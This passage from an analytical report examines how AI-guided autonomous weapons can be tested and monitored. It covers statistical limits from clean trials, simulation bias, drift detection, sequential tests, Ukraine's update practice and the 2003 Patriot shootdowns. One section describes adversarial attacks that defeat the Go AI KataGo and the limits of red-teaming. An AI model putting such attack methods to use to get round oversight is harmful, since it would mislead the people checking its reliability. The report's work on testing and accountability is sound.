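The figures measure how much work the team did and how fast, but not how many of the changes corrected faults, how many introduced new ones, or how often the final software would fail. The setting also wasn't much like war. According to the U.S. Air Force, the software was responding to a simulated threat when Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the aircraft. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an Air Force test pilot, reports that the X-62A still lacked real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and any mission other than air-to-air combat.

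The programme has since begun to fill the first gap. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, reports that AI software using an infrared sensor made 27 intercepts in eight flights. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, identifies the target as a T-38 training jet. Without the number of attempts, the count does not give a success rate, and a training jet in a test does not hide or use decoys as an enemy would. The intercepts also do not show how often the software would pick the wrong aircraft in a crowded sky, the error that matters most for an autonomous weapon.

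DARPA (2026) and the Air Force have converted several ordinary F-16s to carry AI software, with a human supervising, so more flights will follow. A larger fleet will let testers try more versions of the software in more conditions, but they will learn how it selects targets only if they give it several aircraft to choose from and record its choice.

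## How much can a limited number of tests show?

Each live launch of the example munition destroys it, so testers can afford only a few. Suppose a regular unit launches 30 over the desert, and every one that attacks hits an armoured vehicle. A munition that goes wrong fairly often could still produce this result.

### The limit after a clean record

Let p be the unknown probability that a launch ends in an unintended engagement. If launches are independent, the chance that n of them all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly take as an upper limit the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

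(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

After 30 launches without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 9.5 per cent. By the earlier estimate, about 2 per cent of desert launches would hit a civilian vehicle. If a munition has that flaw, there is a 55 per cent chance that 30 launches would produce no such hit, and testers would need 149 launches for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A reusable surrogate aircraft flying 20 missions a day would need four years to complete them, and a single failure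 would raise the number of trials required to about 47,000.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95 per cent figure means a system with a true rate above the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the trials.

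### How war breaks the assumptions

The formula assumes that trials are independent, that they take place in conditions like those of use, and that the weapon stays the same.

Trials are not independent if they share conditions. Suppose the 30 launches took place over three days, ten a day, with the same light, dust and target tanks throughout each day. Each day's launches might then succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, testers have only three independent trials, and the limit rises from 9.5 to 63 per cent. In war, one jammer or one type of camouflage net can defeat every munition in a raid. Salako and Zhao (2022) allow for such dependence in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by including a separate probability that one failure follows another.

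Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can matter. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) presents a worst-case analysis in which confidence first rises as a record without failures grows, then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may just mean that conditions stayed easy.

Conditions in war also differ from those on a test range. Thirty desert launches that hit no civilian vehicles do not show how the weapon would perform in the farming district, where about a third of launches would hit one. Conditions in the desert can change too, for instance if refugees start using a road through it.

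Finally, armies update their weapons. The X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of software over 21 flights, so those flights did not all test the same system. Salako and Muhammad say their results apply only between significant updates or changes of environment. An army that retrained its munitions every month would have to restart its count of tests each time, unless it could justify carrying over earlier evidence.

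Poor records can also make a weapon look better than it is. Salako and Muhammad compared analyses that lump all errors together with ones that separate false alarms from misses. After a single failure, a modest number of further successes could seem enough to restore confidence if errors were lumped together. When they were separated, one case required a thousand times as many successes, and in another no number was enough. Testers of the example munition should therefore record missed tanks and attacks on civilian vehicles separately.

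### Butler and Finelli's argument

In the early 1990s, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. They considered software that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for ten billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

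Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. In the first, engineers plot how the failure rate falls as they remove faults, then extrapolate to the point where it will be low enough. Using data from six programs, Butler and Finelli calculated that finding the last fault the engineers would have to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that these joint failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as showing that the whole system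 is reliable enough.

The same problem would arise if engineers added a second recognition model to the example munition. If each model mistakes 1 per cent of buses for tanks and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about 1 bus in 10,000. However, models trained on similar pictures may be wrong about the same buses. To support the figure of 1 in 10,000, testers would need to run both models on pictures of about 30,000 different buses and find none that both mistook for a tank.

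Few people expect a munition to fail only once in a billion launches, so Butler and Finelli's argument is a weaker objection to weapon testing than it might seem. Three hundred trials without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 100. The difficulty returns when an army uses a weapon on a large scale. An army that plans 10,000 launches and wants a 90 per cent chance of no wrong strikes needs a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000, which would take about 280,000 trials without a failure to show.

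Other specialists have largely accepted the arithmetic. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, was somewhat more hopeful. He argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

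### Evidence from before the trials

A more developed reply is to take into account what assessors already know. Zhao, Salako and colleagues applied this idea to driverless cars. By the standard calculation, a car has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as a human driver. Assessors who were already 90 per cent confident that the car was a hundred times safer than a human would need 69 million miles, while those who were only 10 per cent confident would need 476 million.

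Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, starts from a target failure rate ε and the assessors' confidence θ that developers have met it. It then assumes the least favourable case. If the developers met the target, they only just met it, and if they missed it, the true rate is barely above the limit p that the trials are meant to demonstrate. After n clean trials, the odds that the rate is within the limit are at least

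θ / (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) / (1 − p))ⁿ

Suppose testers want to show that the example munition fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 launches, and its developers aimed for 1 in 10,000. Without prior evidence, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If testers are already 90 per cent confident that the developers met their target, 830 such trials are enough to raise that confidence to 95 per cent. If they are only 10 per cent confident at the start, they need about 5,700.

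Good prior evidence could therefore save nearly three-quarters of the trials, but the 90 per cent figure needs justification. For cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues point to simple backup systems that engineers can verify by conventional means. No simple backup can tell a tank from a bus, so confidence in the munition would depend much more on judgement. If that judgement is too optimistic, the munition will undergo too few trials.

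### Simulation

The operational test office, DOT&E, says that dedicated operational tests alone are not adequate for complex AI. It says a simulator made adequate tests of the F-35 fighter possible by presenting dense enemy defences that testers could not reproduce in the open air. It also wants testers to validate simulators with live data.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show why live data matter. A simulated failure rate can differ from a live one because of chance in the simulated runs, chance in the live trials, or bias in the simulator. Running more simulations reduces only the first. Suppose the simulator draws tarpaulins too smoothly, and the munition therefore fails in 0.5 per cent of simulated missions but 2 per cent of real ones. A million simulated missions would give a precise estimate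 that was a quarter of the true rate. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), existing corrections for such errors depend on explicit assumptions, and none provides a general confidence score for simulation results.

One way to correct simulated results is to run some missions both live and in simulation. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) average the results of all the simulations, then add the average difference between the live and simulated results in the pairs. If 200 paired flights of the munition produced four failures live and one in simulation, testers would add 1.5 percentage points to the simulated failure rate of 0.5 per cent, for an estimate of 2 per cent.

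Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm that picked up objects, using 60 pairs of live and simulated trials. It reduced the number of live trials needed by about 20 to 25 per cent. Even 50,000 simulations could not make the estimate more precise than the 60 pairs allowed. When the simulated and live results did not correlate, the method did not reduce the number of live trials needed.

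The limit of 3/n also applies to paired trials. If 30 paired flights produce no failures, live or simulated, up to 9.5 per cent of missions could still end in a failure that the simulator does not reproduce. Simulation helps find faults and choose which live flights to make, but it cannot by itself show that the failures it misses are rare.

### Covering combinations of conditions

Combinatorial testing, which can cover every pair of settings in 16 trials, is an efficient way to look for faults. It does not produce a failure rate, because the rate also depends on how often each kind of condition occurs in use:

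p = f₁ × p₁ + f₂ × p₂ + …

where f₁ is the share of missions flown in the first kind of condition and p₁ is the failure rate there. Nobody knows these shares for a future war. Ten clean flights in each kind of condition would also leave a failure rate of up to 26 per cent possible in each.

Testing every kind of condition equally does not always find more faults than choosing missions at random. Suppose testers can make 160 flights and have identified 16 kinds of conditions. They could fly ten missions in each kind, or draw missions at random in the proportions expected in use.

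| Fault | Chance of finding it with ten flights per kind | Chance of finding it with random missions |
|---|---|---|
| Half of flights fail in dust storms, which affect 1% of missions | 99.9% | 55% |
| 2% of flights fail in clear midday weather, which covers 60% of missions | 18% | 86% |

The midday fault does more harm because it spoils 1.2 per cent of all missions, while the dust fault spoils 0.5 per cent. Zhao and colleagues (2025) likewise find that neither approach is always better. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. The number of faults that testers find and fix is therefore a poor measure of how much safer a weapon has become.

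### Evidence from earlier versions

After an update, testers would like to count some of the old version's record towards the new one. In the 2020 study, Zhao and colleagues imagine that version A of a driverless car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and that version B is probably no worse. B needs no further miles if assessors are certain that it is no worse, 19 million if they are 99 per cent sure, and 170 million if they are 80 per cent sure.

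B needs more miles than A did because assessors began with 90 per cent confidence that A met a demanding target, whereas for B they have only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than A.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) covers a car that stays the same while its surroundings change. In its example, assessors are 90 per cent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving. Even so, a thousand clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and beyond a certain point more winter evidence adds almost nothing. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

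These methods depend on evidence that the new version or setting is no worse. The example munition's retrained model flagged three times as many civilian vehicles, so it was worse. The assumption is also plainly false for a move from desert to farmland. The desert flights would still be useful evidence about the engine, but not about how often the munition would attack a bus.

### A narrower operating envelope

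The formula does not include the size of the operating envelope, so thirty clean trials give the same limit whether they sample one desert or a whole continent. A narrower envelope helps because testers can concentrate their flights. If they spread 300 clean flights evenly over ten kinds of terrain, the limit for each kind is 9.5 per cent, but if they make all 300 over one desert, the limit there is 1 per cent. A narrower envelope can also lower the true failure rate by excluding places such as the farming district.

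Testers should set the envelope before they see the results, or test again. Suppose two of 100 flights fail, both among the 20 made in haze. Excluding haze leaves 80 flights with no failures and an apparent upper limit of 3.7 per cent on the failure rate. But the haze may have had nothing to do with the failures. If testers look through a dozen such conditions, each present on 20 flights, the chance that at least one will contain both failures by luck is more than one in three. They need new flights without haze to find out whether the new envelope is safer.

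The weapon also has to stay within the conditions it is approved for. Dust may rise during the munition's 30-minute flight, when nobody can recall it. An enemy who learns that it is approved only for desert has a reason to move tanks onto farmland.

### Safety arguments

The Department of Defense's guidebook acknowledges that no single test method provides enough evidence. It recommends assurance cases, which are structured arguments that connect a claim about safety to the evidence for it. The main claim for the example munition might be that no more than 1 per cent of desert launches cause an unintended engagement. Three narrower claims could support it:

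- The model causes an attack on the wrong kind of object in at most 0.5 per cent of launches, according to picture tests and flights.
- The munition strikes outside its rectangle in at most 0.3 per cent, according to jamming tests.
- Crews enter the wrong area or target class in at most 0.2 per cent, according to trials with ordinary units.

The three rates add up to 1 per cent, but the uncertainty about them also accumulates. If testers have 95 per cent confidence in each claim, their confidence that all three are true may be as low as 85 per cent. It could be lower still if two of the claims depend on the same faulty simulator. The list of claims may also be incomplete. For example, none of them covers the possibility that the munition attacks an armoured ambulance because the developers labelled such vehicles as targets.

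Writing the argument out lets critics look for such gaps, but it does not create new evidence. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats a safety argument as something engineers must keep revising after release, using indicators that show whether its claims still hold. An argument for the munition would need the same upkeep, since a new decoy could quickly invalidate the first claim.

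### An enemy who searches for weak points

A failure rate is an average over the conditions that testers sampled, and an enemy can change how often each condition occurs. Suppose 10,000 situations are equally common and the munition fails in only one of them, when a bus has a particular pattern painted on its roof. Its average failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If an enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every bus in the district, the munition will fail whenever it encounters a bus there, and its failure rate could be much higher than 1 in 10,000.

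*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained to attack KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go far better than people do. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games by leading KataGo into serious blunders, though it did not play Go well itself.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. Training KataGo on examples of the attack cut the original attacker's win rate to zero, but after further training with 8 per cent of the computing power used for the defence, the attacker won 92 per cent of games. After nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, a newly trained attacker still won 81 per cent of games against the resulting system. The third defence, a different type of neural network, remained vulnerable to the same class of attack.

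These attackers could query KataGo as often as they liked, while an enemy who sees only a few munitions in flight learns much less. Capturing an intact munition would remove much of that difference. In other respects, Go should have been easy to defend, because an attacker can only make legal moves, whereas an army can paint, cover or imitate almost anything on the ground.

If a red team finds no weak points, testers cannot use its attempts to calculate a limit on the failure rate, such as 3/n, because the attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy will try. Testers can report how much time, access and computing power the team had, so that officials can judge whether an enemy is likely to have more.

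### What a decision-maker can conclude

Suppose 300 independent desert test flights of a munition produce no unintended engagements. An official may conclude that a failure rate above 1 per cent is hard to reconcile with this record, for that version of the munition and in similar conditions. This helps the official decide how many launches to authorise. If the failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of no unintended engagements would be 74 per cent over 30 launches, but only 5 per cent over 300. The record therefore supports a small first deployment more strongly than a large one.

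The official cannot conclude that the munition never fails, or that the same limit applies over farmland, after retraining, or once an enemy has studied a captured munition. Testers know more about this munition than about a rival with only 30 clean flights, but the record does not show that it is safer.

A failure can be much more informative than a success. Suppose a manufacturer claims a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which would take 30,000 launches to support, and the munition attacks a bus during its first 30 launches. If the claim were true, the chance of any failure in 30 launches would be only 0.3 per cent, so the official has good reason to reject it.

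## How is a weapon tested once it is in use?

Suppose an army fields the example munition in January, after 300 test flights over the desert without a failure. Those flights still leave a failure rate of up to 1 per cent possible. The army then makes about 100 attacks a month with the munition, and the developers update its software every month. By December it has had eleven updates, and the traffic, the season and the enemy's habits have also changed.

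### Recording what the weapon does

A munition that destroys itself when it attacks leaves no evidence of why it attacked, so engineers would have to add a transmitter that sends back its position, its scores and its last pictures before impact. When a munition finds no target and crashes unarmed, a patrol may be able to recover its memory. Each record should include the software version, since one depot may hold munitions with both March and June software. Jamming blocks the transmitter and also misleads satellite navigation, so the records will have the most gaps for the flights most likely to go wrong.

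Section 3, paragraph (c), of the U.S. Department of Defense's directive requires the military to collect data on a weapon after its initial operational test, as the operational test office directs, and to test any further changes. Paragraph (d) makes the service that owns the weapon responsible for monitoring it. The service must identify when a change in the weapon's design or surroundings calls for more tests to maintain "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will avoid unintended engagements and resist interference.

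The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires each programme's test strategy to include a monitoring plan and list the measures that testers will have to re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change. The programme manager must also write down the criteria that will trigger new tests and reports after fielding, but the manual does not supply those criteria. A programme could write "retest if wrong identifications double" or "retest if a commander asks", and either would seem to comply. Outsiders cannot check what programmes have written, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

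### Testing each update

Paragraph (c) says that tests of a change must ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". They must also identify any new operating states. The directive defines an operating state as a variable or vector that reflects the status of the system, and a state transition matrix as a matrix that characterises the system's ability to move from one state to another. A simple matrix for the example munition might look like this:

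| From | To search | To track | To dive | To unarmed crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Dive | No | No | – | No |

In March the developers let the munition disarm itself during the dive if the score falls below 0.90, which changes the last cell of the table from "no" to "yes". A new or revised state needs extra tests tailored to it, but a change to the matrix "may require" a new operational test of the whole system, if the operational test office directs it. The requirements differ because a new transition can affect a whole mission. For example, dust might now cause the munition to abandon good attacks, and disarmed munitions would come down in places where none had before.

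In June the developers retrain the model to recognise tanks under nets. The new model flags 3 per cent of civilian vehicles, up from 1 per cent, but the matrix stays the same. The clauses on states therefore require the heavier test for the March update, which probably made the munition safer, but may not apply to the June update, which made it more dangerous. The general duty to test changes does cover retraining, but officials would still have to decide whether telling a bus from a tank counts as a "critical safety feature", which the directive does not define. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* recommended that the department define how senior review would handle retraining. The revised text still leaves monthly retraining to case-by-case judgement.

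A regression test would catch the June fault before any munition carries the new software. Testers rerun the 500 labelled pictures of civilian vehicles, and the June version flags 15, where the May version flagged 5. The test takes minutes because people have already labelled the pictures. The army keeps the May version while the developers try again.

Testers should compare each version with both the previous version and the one that officials originally approved. Suppose a rule allows any update that raises the rate at which the weapon flags civilian vehicles by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Eleven updates could each pass and together raise the rate from 1 per cent to 3.2 per cent. The Department of Defense's manual partly guards against this by requiring test plans to identify how changes in performance relate to earlier tests.

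### Watching for distribution shift

In July, families fleeing the fighting start to use a road through the desert. The number of civilian vehicles in the area that each munition searches rises from about 10 to 30, while the number of armoured vehicles stays at about 10. With the May software, the munition used to flag an average of 9.5 armoured vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones, so about 1 per cent of its attacks hit the wrong kind of vehicle. Now it flags an average of 0.3 civilian vehicles and the same number of armoured ones, so the share rises to 3 per cent.

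A regression test would not show this, because the traffic has changed but the software has not. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports concerns among federal buyers of AI that a model's performance "may degrade over time".

The operating envelope allows at most 20 civilian vehicles, so a crew with a fresh count would not launch. If the last count dates from spring, the army has to detect the change from the munitions' own data. The manual requires testers to enable "timely detection of data drift", which they can do without knowing what any object was. Suppose the munitions film 2,000 vehicles a month, and in spring about 2 per cent, or 40, received an uncertain score between 0.50 and 0.90. In a typical month, chance alone would move that number up or down by about 6. If 100 vehicles receive uncertain scores in July, something has changed, even if several munitions filmed the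 same vehicles.

Such a check is fast, but it cannot show whether the munition is making more mistakes. The extra uncertain scores might come from lorries that the munition correctly leaves alone. The check can also miss the worst errors, because the software treats a lorry that scores 0.98 as an ordinary tank and the lorry does not add to the count of uncertain scores.

### How long does it take to notice more mistakes?

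To measure mistakes directly, analysts need ground truth, or confirmed knowledge of what each target was. They could then use a sequential test, which updates a running score after each attack whose target is confirmed and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Here they would use it to decide whether 1 per cent or 3 per cent of attacks hit the wrong kind of object.

Each outcome changes the score by the logarithm of how much likelier that outcome is at 3 per cent than at 1 per cent:

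wrong target: ln(0.03 / 0.01) = +1.10

right target: ln(0.97 / 0.99) = −0.0204

One wrong target therefore cancels out about 54 right ones. The score tends to fall if the true error rate is 1 per cent, because there are then 99 right targets for every wrong one, and to rise if the rate is 3 per cent, because there are then only about 32.

Analysts also have to choose how often they will accept a wrong answer. If they accept a 5 per cent chance each of an alarm when nothing is wrong and an all-clear when the rate has tripled, the alarm threshold is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, and the all-clear threshold is −2.94.

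At a true rate of 3 per cent, the score rises by an average of

0.03 × 1.10 − 0.97 × 0.0204 = 0.0132

for each confirmed attack. The test ends at the alarm 95 times in 100 and at the all-clear 5 times, so the average final score is 0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94, or 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0132 gives about 200 confirmed outcomes. The true average is slightly higher, because the last wrong target usually carries the score some way past the alarm. A test with a fixed sample would need roughly 500 outcomes for the same error rates.

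Suppose the share of a munition's attacks that hit the wrong target rises from 1 to 3 per cent, and analysts need 200 confirmed outcomes to detect the rise. If they can confirm the outcome of only one attack in five, they will need about 1,000 attacks, which takes ten months at 100 attacks a month. By then the munition will have hit about 30 wrong targets, compared with 10 if the rate had stayed at 1 per cent. If analysts could confirm the outcome of every attack, they would detect the rise after two months and about 6 wrong targets.

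Monthly updates make small changes in the error rate even harder to detect. Each version produces only about 20 confirmed outcomes before the next replaces it, and a version with a 3 per cent error rate has a 54 per cent chance of producing no confirmed mistakes in that time. Analysts can pool results across versions, but only by assuming that the versions behave alike. A jump from 1 to 10 per cent is much easier to detect, taking only about 25 confirmed outcomes on average.

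The calculation also assumes that the rate was already 3 per cent when the test began. In continuous monitoring, it may have been 1 per cent for a long time. If the score were never reset, 1,000 confirmed outcomes at the 1 per cent rate would lower it to about −9, and a later rise to 3 per cent would need more than 900 further outcomes to set off the alarm. Analysts can prevent this by resetting the score to zero whenever it falls below zero, but they then have to accept occasional false alarms, roughly one for every 2,500 confirmed outcomes in this example.

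### Why ground truth is scarce in war

It is harder to establish what a weapon hit in war than on a test range, where engineers place the targets themselves. The munition's own pictures stop at impact, the target is usually on ground the enemy holds, and the enemy may tow away the wreck by morning. Checking the result requires a second drone, which commanders often need for finding the next target.

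The attacks that analysts confirm are unlikely to be typical. Suppose they can confirm only the 200 attacks in every 1,000 that take place on open ground near their own lines, where 1 per cent hit the wrong target. The other 800 take place near roads and villages, where the rate is 3.5 per cent. The overall rate is 3 per cent, but the rate among confirmed attacks will stay at 1 per cent however long analysts wait. To find the overall rate, they would have to pick some attacks at random and send a drone to check each one, even where the location is inconvenient.

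Analysts also make mistakes. If they wrongly record 2 per cent of good strikes as bad, a munition with a 1 per cent error rate will appear to have a rate of about 3 per cent. If they record half of the bad strikes as good, a true rate of 3 per cent will look like 1.5 per cent, and the score will tend to fall towards the all-clear. Analysts are especially likely to mistake a bad strike for a good one when they judge it from the munition's last picture, because whatever misled the model may mislead them too.

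### Harm that never enters the data

Civilian casualties can be missing from a record that looks complete. An analyst who sees a burnt-out vehicle may enter "vehicle destroyed" without knowing who was inside. Relatives may have no safe way to report a death to the army that caused it. And if the munition correctly hits a tank but the blast kills people at a nearby well, a programme that monitored only wrong identifications would count the attack as a success. Such a programme would measure less than the directive covers, because the directive's definition of an unintended engagement includes unacceptable collateral damage.

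The reported error rate also depends on how analysts count unconfirmed attacks. Suppose they can confirm the outcomes of 200 out of 1,000 attacks, and 6 of those 200 were wrong. If they count the other 800 as correct, they will report an error rate of 0.6 per cent, which is lower than the munition's rate in spring. They should instead report an error rate of 3 per cent among confirmed attacks and state that the outcomes of the other 800 are unknown.

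Armies could look for harm outside their own records, in reports from hospitals, residents, aid workers and journalists. They would need staff who know how to check these reports and pass them on to testers. In his June 2026 letter, Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm as these weapons are developed, tested and fielded.

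### Evidence from Ukraine

The most obvious evidence on fast updating comes from the war in Ukraine, where drone makers work closely with front-line units and often change software and radio equipment within weeks as Russian jamming changes. Much of the AI involved handles only part of an attack. In Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 strike on airfields deep inside Russia, operators still selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security. The software could identify and prioritise targets and adjust a drone's flight path after the drone lost its radio link.

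Even that operation's results were disputed. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. It should be far harder to establish what happened to a single vehicle under trees than to large bombers parked on an airfield, which show up in satellite pictures.

Combat feedback in Ukraine mainly measures hits. Units submit video of their strikes to a government scheme and earn points that they can exchange for equipment. This gives developers a lot of footage and quickly shows them whether an updated weapon works despite jamming or can track a moving target. But the scheme rewards confirmed damage to the enemy, so a unit has no reason to submit video of a drone hitting a civilian van.

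In an invented example, one version of a drone's software hits something in 60 of 100 launches, and 1 of the 60 is a civilian vehicle. A new version with a lower threshold hits something in 80, and 5 are civilian. Developers who see only the hits will choose the second version, and if they repeat this every month, they may make the drone more and more dangerous to civilians. It is unknown whether anything like this has happened in Ukraine, because there seem to be no public figures on how often AI-guided drones there attack the wrong targets. Ukraine's experience is therefore good evidence that armies can update such weapons quickly in wartime, but it is not evidence that the updates reduce unintended engagements.

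### Restricting, reverting and withdrawing

The right response to a bad result depends on its cause. If an update is at fault, the army can return to the previous version, though that version may not recognise the enemy's latest camouflage or work with a newer camera. The manual requires testers to support such rollbacks, along with automated alerts, ways to disengage a system and "safer modes", for use if "problematic performance occurs", but it does not define problematic performance.

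Returning to an older version would not protect the refugees on the road, because the older model would make similar mistakes there. The army could instead stop launches in that sector or switch to a safer mode with a threshold of 0.97. By the earlier figures, this mode finds 80 per cent of tanks and flags 0.2 per cent of civilian vehicles. With 10 armoured and 30 civilian vehicles in the area, the share of wrong attacks would fall from 3 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. Testers would have to check the new setting first, as they would any other change.

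In November, aid convoys begin to fit metal cages to their lorries as protection against drones. The model's training data contained no caged lorries, and it scores them at 0.98. The army cannot fix this by returning to an older version or raising the threshold, and it cannot limit the munition to areas without convoys because they travel everywhere. It should withdraw the munition until developers have retrained the model and testers have tested it on caged lorries.

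It is less clear who would order a weapon's withdrawal. Any commander can decline to use a weapon, and the directive requires senior commanders to use these weapons consistently with their testing. But a commander in the field sees only a few strikes and may badly need the munition, while the programme office has data from every unit but no authority to command them. The directive assigns monitoring duties to the services, the under secretary for research, the operational test office and the Pentagon's chief AI office. It does not name anyone who must order a withdrawal, and it has no procedure for the three officials who approved a weapon to revoke their approval.

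Some of this monitoring may not happen as written. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, found that the chief AI office faces collaboration and workforce problems in overseeing the responsible use of AI. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that, according to officials, AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines.

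An army could settle part of the question before fielding by writing down which results lead to which action, and who must take it. For the example munition, the plan might read:

| Result | Action | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 civilian vehicles in the search area | No launch there | Unit commander |
| Uncertain scores double within a month | Fly a surrogate over the sector and check what it sees | Programme office |
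| The sequential test reaches its alarm | Suspend launches in the affected sectors and find the cause | Senior commander |
| A confirmed strike on a bus or ambulance | Pause all launches until investigators report | Senior commander |
| No tested version or setting corrects the fault | Withdraw the munition | An official outside the programme |

The easier an action is to reverse, the less evidence it should require. Pausing use of the munition in one sector for a week does little harm if the alarm turns out to be false, but withdrawing it everywhere might lead to soldiers' deaths. But if the army waited for the sequential test before doing anything, it would probably still be launching at the caged lorries the following spring.

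## Have tests found dangerous failures and prevented harm?

A plan for withdrawing the example munition works only if tests reveal its faults and somebody acts on the results. In practice, tests have sometimes missed dangerous faults, and sometimes they have found one but the people in charge have used the system anyway. Tests have prevented harm only when someone repaired the fault, or kept the weapon out of service, before it could hurt anyone.

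There seems to be no well-documented public case of tests finding dangerous failures or preventing harm for a fielded autonomous weapon that runs on a trained model. The evidence comes from older automated weapons, experimental AI and drone boats, nearly all of them American.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles. Its software classifies each object its radar tracks, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

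During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how each aircraft was shot down. Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew, who had less than ten seconds to decide, let it fire. Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so the system could track targets but not fire. Later, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at once. The missile searched for a ballistic missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it.

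#### What earlier tests had shown

Tests had revealed the misclassification problem before the war. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, investigated the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, and later reviewed some 20 years of test reports. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had indicated that the software could misclassify targets. Developers did not fully fix this in later upgrades, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but never tested whether they could.

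Hawley gives several reasons why nobody acted. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had convinced the Army that the system was reliable, and units learned to trust it "without question". Testers treated operator performance as secondary. When crews did badly, officials tended to call it a training problem that could be fixed later, but these problems mostly went unfixed. Hawley had also warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode, but could not persuade the system's developers.

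Air defences also rely on equipment aboard friendly aircraft that identifies them by answering a coded radio query. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, found that this equipment performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that the problem had never received a robust fix.

#### What the tests could not have shown

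Patriot's automatic procedures were also poorly suited to the mix of aircraft and missiles in the war. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while nine Iraqi missiles threatened the areas Patriot was defending. That is more than 4,000 sorties for each missile, so almost everything in view was a non-target, as in the farming district.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, testers would have needed about 60,000 friendly flights without a shootdown to show that the rate was lower than that. No test programme could have measured the risk so precisely. But testers did not need to measure the rate to know that the software confused one kind of target with another and that operators had been given no reason to doubt the software.

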